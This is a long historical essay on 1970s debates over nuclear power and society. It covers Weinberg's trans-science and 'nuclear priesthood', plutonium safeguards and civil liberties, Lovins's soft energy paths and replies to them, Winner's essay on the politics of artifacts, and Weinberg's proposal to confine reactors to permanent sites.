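Kneese borrowed the term "trans-scientific" from Weinberg when he applied it to the choice about fission. The first example in Weinberg's 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science* was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose the authorities then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Detecting that increase with 95 percent confidence would require about 8 billion mice.

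The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was another example. Engineers estimated it by combining the failure rates of individual parts, and got figures of around one in ten million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). To check this directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and would expect only one accident in that time. And no one could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

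Weinberg also called questions trans-scientific if they concerned how a particular person will behave or what is worth having. He thought scientists should settle strictly scientific questions among themselves. Where science cannot establish the facts, he favoured adversary hearings, in which opponents cross-examine each other before a board. He thought choices about values belonged to politics. Where experts disagree, he wrote, the public has to join in earlier than the experts find comfortable, and its right to take part is "as great as the public demands it to be".

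Weinberg and Kneese both thought experts should supply information and admit where their knowledge stops, but should not make the final decision when values are at stake.

Weinberg and Kneese differed more over which questions science could settle. Weinberg thought experiment and analysis could resolve the dispute about emergency cooling, and he feared that political pressure would force a bad decision before the scientists had finished. Kneese found the failed cooling test alarming and the division among scientists "deeply disturbing to an outsider". Whoever decides where science stops also decides which questions the public gets to argue about. Weinberg left that decision to scientists, although he admitted that they were often reluctant to concede the limits of their science.

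The law professor Harold Green, who returned to the weighing of risks and benefits in the *George Washington Law Review* in 1975, doubted that licensing hearings were fair. By Weinberg's account, Green argued in a 1970 essay that the public's representatives usually knew less than the company's, and that the AEC's staff sided with the company against them. Weinberg replied that many companies found the staff's reviews painfully slow. Slow reviews are some evidence that the staff were thorough, but they do not answer Green's complaint, since staff who have spent months getting a design ready for approval may well defend it at the hearing. Weinberg nevertheless ended his essay with a passage that Green had quoted from the political theorist Harold Laski, who said that expertise has "a certain caste-spirit about it".

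In June 1973, before a conference in Washington, Weinberg circulated an unpublished paper in which he looked for an institution that could last. Speth, Tamplin and Cochran (1974) quoted it at length in *The Plutonium Decision*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Weinberg observed that no government had lasted continuously for a thousand years, while the Catholic Church had lasted about two thousand. A permanent cadre of experts therefore seemed hardly feasible as a national body, and he suggested an international authority, perhaps under the United Nations. The Church was his best example of "a central authority that proclaims and to a degree enforces doctrine".

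Using a church as a model for organising nuclear experts goes well beyond Weinberg's 1972 comparison with a military priesthood. It is also hard to reconcile with his essay on trans-science. The Church may be a good model of longevity, but outsiders have no say in its doctrine, which makes it a poor model of public consent. In the passage that Speth and colleagues quoted, Weinberg did not explain who would appoint the authority or who could overrule it.

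### How guarding plutonium could change the law

In August 1974 the AEC issued a draft environmental statement in favour of plutonium recycling. Companies would extract plutonium from spent fuel and mix it into new fuel for ordinary reactors. This would bring much of the plutonium traffic that Weinberg had expected from breeders, but sooner. Speth and colleagues reported estimates that companies could recover about 140 tons of plutonium by 1985 and 1,700 tons by 2000, a figure that included plutonium from breeders.

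The fullest legal study of what guarding plutonium would mean for civil liberties was Russell Ayres's *Policing Plutonium* (*Harvard Civil Rights–Civil Liberties Law Review*, 1975). Amory Lovins and Langdon Winner, two later critics of nuclear power, drew on it. Ayres started from the fact that separated plutonium needs no heavy shielding, so a few people can carry it off and work on it. Bookkeeping could not fully protect it, because the Atomic Energy Commission tolerated an error of 0.5 percent in its plutonium accounts, and a careful employee could take small amounts without exceeding that. The owners of the plutonium would therefore need to know which employees they could trust.

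Ayres had good evidence on personnel vetting. In 1974 Congress had authorised the AEC to have the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers investigated. Managers at the Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, were already making workers take lie-detector tests. They asked whether a worker had talked to newspaper reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had an affair with a colleague. They demoted those who refused the test. Ayres was still forecasting that the AEC would write intrusive rules under the new law and that judges would accept them, but the practice at Cimarron made the forecast reasonable.

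Vetting does nothing about thieves from outside the plant, so the next step is surveillance. The Rosenbaum Report, written by consultants to the AEC, had recommended preparing for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders. The consultants also wanted timely intelligence on groups that might attempt a theft, and considered infiltration the most important way to get it. Ayres noted that the courts already allowed almost unlimited use of informers. Judges had also granted all 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and all but five of 860 in 1972. Ayres inferred that covert surveillance would be used on a large scale, though the AEC had not mentioned it in its draft statement. Speth and colleagues cited a *New York Times* report that the Texas state police were keeping files on opponents of nuclear power plants, which shows that critics of the industry could attract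 police attention even before recycling began.

If a theft succeeded anyway, the police would have to find the plutonium. Well-sealed plutonium gives off too little radiation to detect from a distance, so Ayres expected officers to search buildings one by one. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires a warrant that describes the particular place to be searched. But in a 1967 case about housing inspections, the Supreme Court weighed the need for the search against the intrusion and allowed warrants covering whole areas. A judge who applied that test to a missing bomb would almost certainly approve searching a neighbourhood, and perhaps a city. Ayres also foresaw curfews, military detention and martial law, and brutal interrogations if the thieves set a deadline of only a few hours.

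Ayres was forecasting in this last part. He had no plutonium theft to study, and the few courts that had dealt with mass searches had ruled against the police. He thought judges would rule differently when a city might otherwise be lost, which is plausible but untested.

Ayres mainly argued that the only good time to weigh the cost to liberty was before plutonium recycling began. Once companies were shipping plutonium, each new security measure would look reasonable compared with the disaster it might prevent, and judges would keep making exceptions. Kneese had made a similar argument about waste, but Ayres thought the irreversible damage would be to the law. He wanted the AEC to discuss civil liberties in its environmental statement, though he admitted that this was a novel reading of the law. He ended by warning that an authoritarian "nuclear priesthood" might replace the traditional institutions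 of law enforcement. He meant a powerful central security authority, whereas Weinberg's priesthood consisted mainly of the experts who understood the machines.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, said it had decided to write a new draft on safeguards before making any decision on the wide use of plutonium fuel. It also paid for a report on civil liberties by John Barton, a law professor at Stanford, who finished it in October 1975. In *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, an article in the 1980–81 volume of a New York University law review, Barton recalled his main finding that the most serious threat was the general surveillance that might accompany recycling, and that emergencies mattered less. Routine surveillance, unlike an emergency search, continues for as long as the industry does. A reader of Ayres's most dramatic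 pages might have put the emphasis on emergencies instead.

The later article gives some evidence of whether the forecasts came true. By 1981, rules for vetting people with access to plutonium were in force, but the federal police force that the AEC had favoured for plutonium had never been created. Private guards protected the plants and could use deadly force only to defend themselves or others. Barton thought the country was very unlikely to recycle plutonium in any quantity, so the general surveillance he had feared would probably not follow. The public's reaction to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, also encouraged him, because people blamed the government instead of offering it more power. He admitted that one example was not a solid basis for prediction. An accident is also a poor test of how people would react to a theft.

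### The burden that already existed

A defender of nuclear power could reply that the government already had plutonium and had to guard it whatever happened to civilian reactors. The facts partly support this reply. Speth and colleagues counted about a million people who had been trained to handle, move or operate nuclear weapons. They also reported that during the 1973 Middle East war the AEC gave shoot-to-kill orders to staff in charge of making, shipping and storing the weapons. In a 1977 appendix, *Description of Safeguards Technology and Procedures*, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, estimated that there were 1,000 to 1,500 significant shipments of bomb-usable material each year, fewer than 100 of them privately owned.

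Kneese had considered the same reply for waste, that the country had already accumulated so much that more would hardly matter, and rejected it. According to the projections he was given, civilian waste would contain more radioactivity than military waste by about 1980, and by 2020 military waste would account for a small percentage of the total.

This answer is hard to reconcile with his claim that even a few decades of fission would create the burden, since, as West noted, the weapons programme had arguably created it already. His position is stronger if one distinguishes the duty to guard the waste, which existed by 1973, from the possible harm of neglecting it, which grows with the amount of waste.

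Similarly, the threat to civil liberties depended partly on whether the country recycled plutonium. OTA estimated that private facilities held probably less than 1,000 kilograms of it, whereas companies might have recovered 1,700 tons by 2000. A search for a stolen warhead would be as drastic as a search for stolen reactor fuel, so the government might claim emergency powers even without recycling. But the number of people it had to vet and watch would depend on the number of workers, plants and shipments. In 1975 the country could still largely avoid this vetting and surveillance by deciding against recycling, and Barton considered them the most serious harm.

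## Soft-energy critics and Weinberg's replies, 1976–80

Kneese and Ayres objected to the waste and plutonium that fission leaves behind. Amory Lovins, an American physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, also objected to the kind of energy economy that came with nuclear power. In *Energy Strategy*, an article in the October issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Lovins (1976) argued that this economy would make nuclear power unattractive even if it were clean, safe, economic and assured of fuel.

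Officials in charge of federal nuclear research had three groups of consultants assess Amory Lovins's views. Simard (1978), in *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Paths*, summarised their findings for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Weinberg's old employer. Simard mentioned a report that readers had asked *Foreign Affairs* for more reprints of Lovins's article than of any other in its history.

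### Two energy paths

Lovins compared two ways the United States might meet its energy needs over the next fifty years. On the hard path, which extended existing policy, the country would mine and drill as fast as it could and turn more and more of the fuel into electricity at large plants. He estimated that this would require 450 to 800 reactors by 2000, including perhaps 80 breeders, each loaded with 2.5 tons of plutonium.

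On the soft path, Americans would use energy much more efficiently, develop renewable sources and burn coal as a stopgap for a few decades. Lovins used "soft" for technologies that run on sun, wind or vegetation, come in many varieties, suit the size of the job and need no special training to use. They could still be sophisticated. A year later, in Mother Earth News' *The Plowboy Interview*, he gave the example of his pocket calculator, which was very complicated, but "I run it . . . it doesn't run me." He controlled only its use, however, and few calculator owners could have built one or had any say in how the factory ran.

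Lovins's case against big power stations began with the energy they waste. A station that burns fuel turns roughly a third of the fuel's energy into electricity and loses the rest as heat. That loss is acceptable for motors, lamps and smelters, which need electricity. But heat made up 58 percent of American energy use at the point of consumption, about half of it below the boiling point of water, and Lovins compared heating a room with electricity to "cutting butter with a chainsaw". He calculated that only 8 percent of the country's energy needs called for electricity. Electricity already supplied 13 percent, and on the hard path it would supply 20 to 40 percent by 2000. If he was right, insulation, better machines and solar collectors could replace most of the planned stations, usually for less money.

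The stations would also require enormous amounts of capital. In the 1960s, supplying customers with the equivalent of one more barrel of oil a day took a few thousand dollars of investment, in 1976 money. For nuclear electricity he put the figure at $200,000 to $300,000. President Ford's ten-year energy programme would have needed about three-quarters of the country's net private investment, compared with the quarter that the energy industries had recently been taking.

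### What follows from a large grid

Lovins argued that if markets would not pay for the hard path, the government would have to. He expected subsidies, bailouts, compulsory purchase of land, and laws that diverted skilled labour and materials away from whoever had the weakest lobby. He found it odd that people described such a system as a bastion of free enterprise.

The grid would also make people depend on strangers. Someone whose solar heater breaks can call a plumber, while someone on a large grid relies on a "bureaucratized, technical elite who have probably never heard of you". That elite would decide how much energy each person got and at what price. Farming districts would put up with the power stations while suburbs got most of the benefit.

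Lovins also thought that a single rifleman could probably black out a typical city, and that governments might respond to this weakness with controls "akin to a garrison state", especially in times of unrest, when dissidents might target the grid. He was right about the weakness. In December 2022 somebody shot at two electricity substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. The county imposed a night curfew and lifted it when the power came back a few days later. The case gives some support to his claim that blackouts invite emergency controls, but not to the idea that the controls stay.

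His point about shutdowns bears more directly on Weinberg. A fault in one reactor may be present in every reactor of the same design. The prudent response is to shut them all down, but a country that gets most of its electricity from them may have to choose between blackouts and running reactors it has reason to distrust. Lovins thought the cost of stopping, "often many dollars a second", already weighed too heavily at individual plants. The figure is plausible, since a reactor of 1 million kilowatts earns about $8 a second at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour. Weinberg's bargain depends on vigilance, which sometimes means shutting down a reactor because something looks wrong, and that becomes more expensive as a country relies more on its reactors.

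Lovins thought that people who work on any demanding technology come to identify its success with the public's welfare as well as their own, and that the work leaves them little time to learn about alternatives. Officials and specialists also move between the agencies that make policy and those that build things. A profession could come to overrate its own importance in this way without anybody lying, and Lovins did not accuse nuclear engineers of bad faith. Weinberg is a mixed example. He had spent his career on reactors, but he had also quarrelled with the AEC about their safety. In June 1976 a study by his new think tank, the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, concluded that the standard forecasts of energy demand were far too high, and Lovins cited it in support of his case.

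### What fission adds

Lovins separately listed the effects he blamed on fission itself. He argued that preventing the theft and violent use of nuclear materials would require some loss of civil liberties, citing Ayres and Barton. Because the hazards were disputed and perhaps unknowable, governments might be tempted to leave decisions to experts, a point for which he cited Harold Green. Guarding long-lived waste would imply "some form of hierarchical social rigidity or homogeneity" to protect the "technological priesthood" from social upheaval.

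Some of Lovins's arguments concern centralised power in general, and others concern nuclear materials. If a country replaced every reactor with a coal-fired station of the same size, plutonium and long-lived waste would stop accumulating, but the distant elite, the huge investments, the rifleman and the lobby of sincere specialists would all remain. A country that switched to small, scattered solar heaters after an earlier nuclear programme would solve the problems of the grid but still have to guard its spent fuel. Lovins's statement that perfect nuclear power would be unattractive therefore rests entirely on centralisation, and it counts against big coal plants just as much. The consultants from the University of California, Davis, whom Simard summarised, similarly called the choice about nuclear energy "fundamentally separable" from the general issues Lovins had raised. They also suspected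 that dislike of nuclear power lay behind much of his enthusiasm for soft technology.

Lovins mentioned the priesthood only in a clause of a long sentence, but the remark changes Weinberg's argument considerably. Weinberg had argued that the people who look after nuclear energy must be exceptional. Lovins pointed out that they could do their job for centuries only if the society around them stayed calm, so everybody else would have to behave predictably too. Weinberg admitted much the same when he asked for long-lived institutions and social stability. The two men therefore largely agreed about what fission required, but Lovins, unlike Weinberg, thought no energy was worth it.

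The clause is much stronger for surface stores, where a civil war could interrupt care of the waste, than for deep burial, and Lovins did not discuss the difference. He also did not explain his claim that technical success in reducing nuclear hazards "might enhance" the need for social engineering. People might build more reactors if they were safer, which would create more waste to guard. But a design that did not need skilled operators would reduce the demands on society, which is what Weinberg meant by a technological fix.

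### Energy, time and freedom

In October 1976 Weinberg had Lovins speak at Oak Ridge. He found him articulate but "so wrong headed", according to *Two paths to Copenhagen* (2009), a post on the Nuclear Green blog that quotes both men at length and sides firmly with Weinberg. In December Weinberg reviewed *Non-Nuclear Futures*, a 1975 book by Lovins and John Price, for the journal *Energy Policy*.

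Weinberg first complained that a book with that title did not describe a non-nuclear future. Lovins and Price had written that a critic who shows a policy to be mistaken need not offer another. Weinberg replied that this was inadequate when the choice was real, and asked "what then?" if the critics succeeded and society gave up nuclear energy. This was a fair question to put to the book, but by the time the review appeared, Lovins had described his alternative at length in *Foreign Affairs*, and he referred Weinberg to it in his answer.

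Weinberg then pointed out that the book criticized more than fission. Lovins and Price had written that low-energy futures can, "but need not", be pluralistic, "whereas high-energy futures are bound to be coercive". Weinberg objected that they were blaming energy itself. He thought mass communication threatened freedom far more than central power stations did, and cited Hitler's use of the radio.

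The radio example shows that other technologies can be dangerous, which does not contradict Lovins. Examples of poor and despotic societies would not have refuted him either, because he had granted that using little energy does not guarantee freedom. But his claim that high-energy futures are "bound to be coercive" is too strong. Canada and Sweden used a great deal of energy per person in 1976, much of it delivered from large dams over long power lines, and by ordinary standards they were among the freest countries in the world. Lovins had already taken a better position in *Foreign Affairs*, where he wrote that the difference between his two paths rested "not on how much energy is used" but on the technical and political structure of the system. He also softened the prediction there, saying only that the social changes on a hard path were "apt to be" less compatible with freedom.

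Weinberg's positive argument was that time is "precious, a limited resource", and that people should be free to accept some environmental damage in return for using their hours as they chose. Driving to work instead of cycling, or using a washing machine, takes more energy but saves time. The argument is a useful corrective to the idea that frugality requires no sacrifice. Consultants at the Energy Research Group, one of the firms that Simard summarised, similarly said that people have wanted less effort and hardship for centuries, if not millennia.

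But people save time through the services that energy provides, such as clean clothes and the trip to work, and Lovins was arguing that they could have these with far less fuel. A washing machine that uses half the electricity saves just as much time. He also suspected that a good deal of driving was involuntary, because cars had spread homes and workplaces so far apart. Weinberg's argument is good against anyone who wants people to do without machines, but it is much less effective against the *Foreign Affairs* article, which mostly calls for better ones.

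*Two paths to Copenhagen* adds that Lovins presumably flew to Oak Ridge to say all this, and takes the flight as evidence of inconsistency. But his soft path included transport running on fuel made from crop and forestry wastes, and he did not oppose travel as such.

### Carbon dioxide and the coal bridge

Weinberg's reply on carbon dioxide was much stronger. Lovins and Price had worried about waste heat from power stations. Weinberg answered that the carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel stations would warm the atmosphere about thirty times as much as the heat, so a critic of fission who considered only the heat was overlooking the larger danger. He asked, "Can we really ignore CO2 during the coal burning, fission free bridge?"

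Lovins answered that he was worried about carbon dioxide, but that the world was going to burn so much coal anyway that nuclear power would hardly help. This answer was incomplete, but his *Foreign Affairs* article gives it some support. The hard path he described there included 500 to 800 huge coal-fired stations as well as the reactors, and he warned that it would make a doubling of carbon dioxide early in the next century "virtually unavoidable". His soft path also needed more coal, but mining would less than double at its peak and then decline. The soft path was therefore better for the climate than the hard path as he described it.

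But he was comparing only two paths. A country could also build reactors instead of coal stations, as Weinberg wanted, or improve efficiency and develop solar energy while keeping its reactors running. Lovins ruled out such combinations. He insisted that the paths were "mutually exclusive", because spending money, skill and political attention on one would deprive the other of them. All three groups of consultants in Simard's summary disputed this. The Energy Research Group thought someone could want to keep the existing large plants and also want conservation and solar heating.

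Weinberg later stated his position in more balanced terms. When the Carter administration turned to coal, he wrote that carbon dioxide was coal's counterpart to the spread of nuclear weapons, since both dangers were global, uncertain and possibly catastrophic. He suggested that reactors might have to serve as a "coal-free bridge" to fusion, breeders or solar energy. He also allowed, as he had not in 1972, that future generations might judge both coal and nuclear energy to be "fatally flawed", in which case people would have to find a way to live on solar energy alone.

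In March 1978 Weinberg reviewed Lovins's next book, *Soft Energy Paths*, for the same journal, and Lovins replied in the following issue with *Utopias in conflict* (1978). The word "utopias" fits both men's positions, since no rich industrial country had ever run on solar energy or guarded a thousand reactors for centuries. In his earlier review, Weinberg had conceded that so much of the argument was trans-scientific that nobody could prove either Lovins or the advocates of nuclear power wrong.

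### Forecasts and results

The energy totals could at least be checked later. National demand in 2000 was about 95 quads in Lovins's soft path and about 160 in his hard path. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, and the country was using about 75 quads a year in 1976.) Weinberg's institute expected 101 to 126 and thought the lower end more likely. The Energy Research Group collected other people's estimates, which averaged 118.8.

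The United States used just under 100 quads in 2000, very close to Lovins's figure and to the low end of the range from Weinberg's institute, and far below the hard path. Lovins had called his paths illustrations, not forecasts, so he deserves limited credit for the exact number, but he had identified the direction when few others had. In a table in Rain, an Oregon magazine, he sorted forecasts for 2000 as "beyond the pale", heresy, conventional wisdom or superstition. He classed his own 1972 figure of 125 quads as beyond the pale. He classed an almost identical 1976 figure from the federal energy research agency as conventional wisdom, and a 1978 figure of 124 quads as superstition.

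Lovins was less accurate about supply. He expected soft technologies to exceed the most optimistic federal forecasts for nuclear electricity in the 1990s and to meet virtually all of the country's energy needs by 2025. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths. Trellis' *trip down soft energy path*, a sympathetic look back, concedes that he foresaw demand better than supply, and blames national policy, which strong lobbies had pressured. From 1978 to 1987, for example, the law kept natural gas out of power plants and the government encouraged coal. This explanation may well be right, but it counts against Lovins's argument that the cheaper path would be easier to follow.

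The hard path did not happen either. In 2000 the United States had 104 reactors, not 450, and no commercial breeders. A large grid and about a hundred reactors did not bring the garrison state that Lovins feared, but nobody can say whether several hundred reactors would have. Weinberg's 1972 verdict depended on a need for vast amounts of energy. Between 1976 and 2000, however, American economic output more than doubled while energy use rose by only about a third, so the benefit side of his bargain was smaller than he had assumed.

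### Would soft technology bring democracy?

Lovins expected the soft path to be freer as well as cheaper, but critics from quite different camps doubted this. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collected ten hostile essays, including "The Soft Path, the Yellow Brick Road, and Pie in the Sky". Simard's consulting report was more measured. The nuclear side of the Department of Energy paid for it, which is a reason to read it with some care, but several of its points are good.

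The Energy Research Group thought small local institutions were as likely as multinational companies to become impersonal and bureaucratic. It added that solar heaters would be cheap only if mass-produced, which would require large manufacturers and distributors. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien, the second firm, noted that households' demand for heat peaks at different times, so they benefit from sharing one hot-water store. But to share one, they must live close together and agree on how to run it, and people with no interest in energy would have to "get involved". District heating, which pipes hot water to many buildings, also favours dense settlement. Lovins had said that soft technologies could fit any pattern of settlement, but his own favourite examples do not fully support this.

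The critique was less convincing on cost, because it compared totals for periods of different lengths. The Energy Research Group estimated that the soft path would need $2.1 to $4.1 trillion of investment by 2000, two to four times the $1 trillion that Lovins had criticised in President Ford's programme, and concluded that capital would be at least as scarce on the soft path. Ford's programme covered ten years and the group's estimate about twenty-five. The annual figures are roughly $84 to $164 billion for the soft path and $100 billion for Ford's programme. This is still a serious difficulty for Lovins, but a much smaller one than the totals suggest.

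Lovins also drew criticism from his own side. Brian Martin reviewed his work in 1977 for the magazine of Friends of the Earth in Australia and later developed the argument. Martin admired the work, gave copies to friends and shared Lovins's hopes for local control, but he denied that the technology would deliver it. Solar heaters are easier to make locally than reactors, he argued, but a large company can also make them, sell them through ordinary shops and leave everyone else as powerless as before. Well-off suburban families with roofs, land and savings would benefit first. Martin expected governments and companies to resist soft technologies for a while and then adopt them in forms that left ownership and inequality alone. He thought something similar had happened with universal schooling, votes for all and legal trade unions, each of which had once seemed to threaten the established order.

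Lovins had written in *Soft Energy Paths* that central management of a soft path "simply would not work". Martin thought such management was likely, and he traced the disagreement to Lovins's intended readers. In his view, Lovins was writing for policymakers and trying not to alarm them, so he said a lot about insulation and tax incentives and very little about who would own the factories. The *Foreign Affairs* article gives central government a lot to do. Washington was to phase out nuclear power, end subsidies, break up the giant energy companies and get more than 3,000 building codes reformed. Lovins insisted that incentives and education would achieve all this without coercion, but a government would need considerable power to carry out such a programme.

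The later history of solar power supports Martin. Large factories, mostly in China, now make most of the world's solar panels, and companies install many of them in fields that cover hundreds of acres and feed the same high-voltage grid. A family with panels on its roof gains some independence, but the technology has proved quite compatible with big companies and distant experts. In *The Soft Energy Controversy*, Ghosn likewise credits Lovins with showing that energy choices are political, but doubts that dividing technologies into hard and soft is a good way to get a different society.

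### Winner on what machines require

Martin's point depends on a distinction between what a technology requires and what it merely allows. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, drew that distinction in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", a widely read essay published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1980.

Winner began with machines whose political effects come from how people designed or introduced them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and the number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. This didn't require a plot against small farmers, but a different machine, or a different way of paying for it, might have kept more of them in business.

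He then considered technologies that might be political by nature, whatever their design. The strong version of this claim is that a technology *requires* a particular form of authority. The weaker version is that it is strongly *compatible* with one form of authority and fits others less well. Winner modelled the strong version on Friedrich Engels, who argued in the 1870s that cotton mills, railways and ships at sea need someone in command under any economic system, including socialism. Winner also distinguished the conditions needed inside a technical system from those needed in the society around it, since a ship may need a captain even if its country does not need a king.

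Winner's clearest case was the atomic bomb. As long as it exists, he wrote, it has to be "controlled by a centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command". Winner, a critic, was describing what Weinberg had called a military priesthood. He treated solar energy as an example of the weaker claim, since its supporters said that it was compatible with democracy, not that it guaranteed it. Railways, factories and power stations fell between the two. Managers run most of them through hierarchies, which shows that hierarchy works, but whether it is required depends on a judgment about what is practically necessary.

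Winner worried most about how that judgment gets used. In a society that depends on large systems, he argued, the need to keep them running starts to outweigh every other reason. Someone proposes giving workers or the public more say and hears that this is "no way to run a railroad". The reply may be true, but it ends the discussion, and appeals to justice or liberty begin to look naive even where the railway would run well under the proposal. He had the same worry about plutonium. He drew on Ayres's forecasts of surveillance and searches, and feared that once a country depended on plutonium, people who objected to these precautions would seem like dreamers.

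### Weinberg's argument after Winner

Weinberg predicted that reactors would have the same sort of requirements as the bomb. In Winner's terms, this is a strong claim, and it holds inside the plant, where a trained person must be able to shut the reactor down as soon as an alarm sounds, without waiting for a group decision. For the bomb, the claim also holds well outside the silo, because a government has to decide who may order its use and keep everyone else away.

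The claim is much harder to support outside a civilian reactor. By 1980 dozens of companies ran reactors for profit in the United States, a state monopoly ran them in France, and government ministries ran them in the Soviet Union. Decay heat is the same in all three countries, so it cannot have dictated these arrangements. Reactors seem to require a disciplined control room but to be compatible with very different kinds of government. Similarly, Lovins's large grid is at most compatible with a garrison state and does not require one.

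Managing nuclear waste is a harder case, because thirty years of experience cannot show what a duty lasting many centuries requires. Even if the work requires experts, it does not have to be done by the ones now in charge. An engineer can rightly say that only experts can run a reactor, but he is mistaken if he concludes that only experts should appoint, inspect or dismiss them, since the physics does not settle that question. Weinberg mostly avoided this mistake, although engineers had already made a bargain that left little for politics to decide.

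How much choice people still have about nuclear power depends largely on when they ask. In November 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to open the completed reactor at Zwentendorf. It had never run, so it had no decay heat or spent fuel, and the country lost only the money. In March 1980, when Sweden already had six reactors running, its voters chose to complete a programme of twelve and then phase it out. Parliament set 2010 as the end date, but ten of the reactors were still running that year.

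## Weinberg's plan for a professional workforce and the response to Three Mile Island

In the years before the Austrian and Swedish votes, Weinberg was trying to design a nuclear industry that its opponents could accept. American voters had recently defeated several proposals to halt nuclear construction, by about two to one, and many in the industry took this as permission to continue. In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, published in 1978 in the Caltech magazine *Engineering and Science*, Weinberg argued that a main source of energy will not survive if a third of the public fears or rejects it.

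Between 1976 and 1979, Weinberg turned his 1972 demand for vigilant and long-lived institutions into proposals about land, companies and jobs. He now wrote of a nuclear "cadre" or "corps" instead of a priesthood.

### The meeting at Gatlinburg

In December 1976 about thirty people met at Gatlinburg, Tennessee, to discuss a draft of the plan. Weinberg had invited only people who could accept nuclear power under some circumstances, and he admitted that supporters of nuclear power outnumbered critics. His draft had described the cadre as a government body. He told the meeting that this had "evoked more violent reaction than everything else that I said", and he now thought the cadre need not belong to the government. The executives present still disliked the idea. W. Kenneth Davis of Bechtel, a builder of power stations, saw no need for the government to take over the industry, and John Selby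 of Consumers Power did not want to give up private enterprise for the sake of breeder reactors.

H. G. MacPherson, of Weinberg's institute, gave a reason to doubt the existing companies. He said that about twelve years earlier, separate utilities had committed to some 55 very large reactors when the largest in operation produced 180 megawatts. He thought a unified industry would have moved more slowly.

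Dean Abrahamson of the University of Minnesota questioned whether he should be at the meeting at all. *Condensed Workshop Proceedings* (Ohanian, 1977) records that he called it a "council of elders" of the nuclear establishment. He recalled a similar private meeting about six years earlier, at which AEC officials had treated everyone outside the industry as a client, meaning someone "dependent and passive". He said that discussing the public's business in private was never very satisfactory.

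The workshop outline partly supports Abrahamson. According to the outline, decisions about nuclear power had largely moved into public but still had to depend on the "enlightened and dispassionate guidance of the experts". At the end Weinberg acknowledged that nobody had settled how much the public should take part, or how to make that legitimate. Abrahamson's complaint was therefore about how Weinberg was designing the cadre, and it would have applied even if every proposal had been sensible.

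### Why a bigger industry needs better custodians

Weinberg divided the nuclear future into two phases. In Phase I, ordinary reactors would use up the affordable uranium. He estimated American reserves at 3.5 million tons, enough to run 500 large reactors for about fifty years. In Phase II, breeders would take over and might run for as long as people used energy.

Weinberg took his estimate of accident risk from a 1975 study for the NRC directed by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which gives slightly more than one meltdown over the 25,000 reactor-years of Phase I. Weinberg expected safety to keep improving, so he thought Phase I would probably pass without a serious meltdown and needed only modest reforms.

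Phase II was different because of its size. In 1979 Weinberg gave the example of reactors that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident per year. On average, 100 such reactors would have one accident every 200 years, while 10,000, the number he thought the world might eventually build, would have one every two years.

Rasmussen thought his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, though the published study gave a range half as wide. A later review for the NRC, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, generally praised his methods but found the uncertainty even greater. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. The top row is Rasmussen's pessimistic limit, the middle row is Weinberg's example, and the bottom row is the official American target for breeder meltdowns.

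| Chance per reactor-year | 100 reactors | 10,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | one accident in 20 years | five accidents a year |
| 1 in 20,000 | one in 200 years | one in 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | one in 10,000 years | one in 100 years |

There was not yet enough operating experience to tell which row was right. Before 1979, light-water reactors (the ordinary kind) outside the communist countries had run for about 500 reactor-years without a meltdown, and the American nuclear navy raised the total to about 1,500. Weinberg thought this came close to vindicating the limit of 1 in 2,000. But at that rate, 1,500 reactor-years would pass without a meltdown almost half the time. With 95 percent confidence, the record ruled out only rates higher than about 1 in 500.

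Weinberg worried that accidents would become more frequent as more reactors were built, and that the public would lose confidence in them. He accepted that growth would not raise the risk to a person living beside a reactor, and the extra reactors would also supply extra energy. But he compared reactors with aircraft. A Swedish engineer had calculated around 1960 that if air travel kept growing at a constant accident rate, there would be several serious crashes a day by 2000. Each passenger would be as safe as before, but people would stop trusting airlines. Television, Weinberg wrote, "converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere". Authorities also ground every aircraft of one type when a few fail, and he expected them to shut down breeders in the same way.

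To keep accidents as rare with 10,000 reactors as with 100, the industry would have to make each reactor a hundred times safer. Engineers could do part of this. In *Toward an Acceptable Nuclear Future*, a talk in Salzburg, Weinberg (1977) mentioned that two check valves in one small pipe accounted for a significant part of Rasmussen's risk estimate, and such a fault is fairly easy to fix. But as engineers remove mechanical faults, human error makes up more of the remaining risk. The workforce therefore has to improve while it grows, which is hard for any profession. Weinberg expected about 200,000 people to run 1,000 American breeders. At the same ratio, 10,000 breeders would need two million.

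Handling plutonium would become harder too. In Salzburg, Weinberg estimated that 5,000 very large breeders would send about 100 tons of plutonium through the reprocessing plants every day. Ayres said the AEC tolerated an error of 0.5 percent in plutonium accounts. With that error, the plants could lose track of half a ton a day, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

### Permanent sites

Weinberg's main proposal was to confine nuclear power to a few large sites forever. By 1979 he had found about 80 sparsely populated sites, either operating or under construction. Each might eventually hold ten reactors, up from an average of fewer than two. Zoning would limit the population within five miles of each site. A hundred such zones would cover 7,500 square miles, but nuclear operations would need only about 200 square miles, and farmers could use the rest.

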